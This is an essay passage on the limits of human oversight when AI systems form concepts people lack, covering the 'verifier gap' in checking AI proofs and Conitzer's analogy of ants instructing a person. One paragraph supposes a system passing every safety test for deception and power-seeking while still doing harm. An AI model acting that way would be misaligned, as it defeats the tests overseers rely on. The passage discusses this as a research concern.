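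They might still be unable to follow it. A computer can confirm that each of a million steps is correct even if nobody can see why the whole proof works. Pierucci and colleagues also mention a result from earlier in 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture connected with Paul Erdős's problem of how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But people could evidently understand that argument, because Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians checked and analysed it.

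OpenAI published a large collection of further mathematical results in October 2026. Checking whether the proofs are correct will be easier than establishing whether they contain important new concepts. A checker can confirm that a proof uses a definition properly, but not that the definition will be useful elsewhere. Cao and Yang call this kind of difficulty the verifier gap.

### Giving instructions in concepts that fit badly

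Concepts that people could eventually learn might still cause trouble if people have to instruct an AI system before learning them. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses an analogy with ants to ask what it would mean to instruct an AI system if our concepts describe its options poorly.

Suppose some ants could give instructions to a person but had only concepts like FOOD, NEST and ENEMY. They tell her to keep the nest full of food and free of enemies. She could leave sugar nearby and chase away the beetles. She could also move the colony to a glass tank in a museum, where it would have plenty of food and no enemies. The ants might much prefer one of these to the other, but they have no way to ask for it. It isn't clear whether a tank counts as a nest, because they have never had to apply the concept to one. Their instruction also has no obvious bearing on whether she should sell her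 land, although the buyer may build a car park over the nest.

A person who instructed an AI system could be in a similar position. Her instruction might seem clear to her, and the system might follow it exactly, but the system would still have to choose between outcomes that differ in ways she can't describe. Pierucci and colleagues have a related worry about safety tests. Researchers test for deception, the pursuit of power and other dangers they know how to define. If a system's behaviour depended on a distinction nobody had thought of, it could pass every test and still do something harmful.

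The analogy exaggerates our difficulty in one way, because people can learn new concepts and ants presumably can't learn what a museum is. If the grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero, they could now give it instructions they couldn't have given before. But even after their lessons, the four grandmasters, who are among the best players in the world, found AlphaZero's move in fewer than half of the puzzles. If a system formed new concepts faster than people could learn them, its users might never know them all, even if they could eventually learn any one of them.

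Another difference is that a language model already has most of our concepts, because it learned them from us. The person can't ask the ants whether they would mind living in a tank, but a system could explain its options to us in our own terms. Similarly, a surgeon doesn't have to teach a patient the anatomy of the eye to tell her that an operation might leave her blind. But we would have to trust the system to be honest and to know which differences between the options matter to us.

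We could also check the results without understanding how the system produced them. The herders can lend their animals to a trader who understands arithmetic, and use their pebbles to check that he brings them all back.

Explanations and checks of this kind work only when people can express what they care about. In 1960, an employer could have told his managers to treat women fairly and report to him every month. Even if the managers had followed the instruction as most people then understood it, their reports would have had no heading for what later happened to Carmita Wood.
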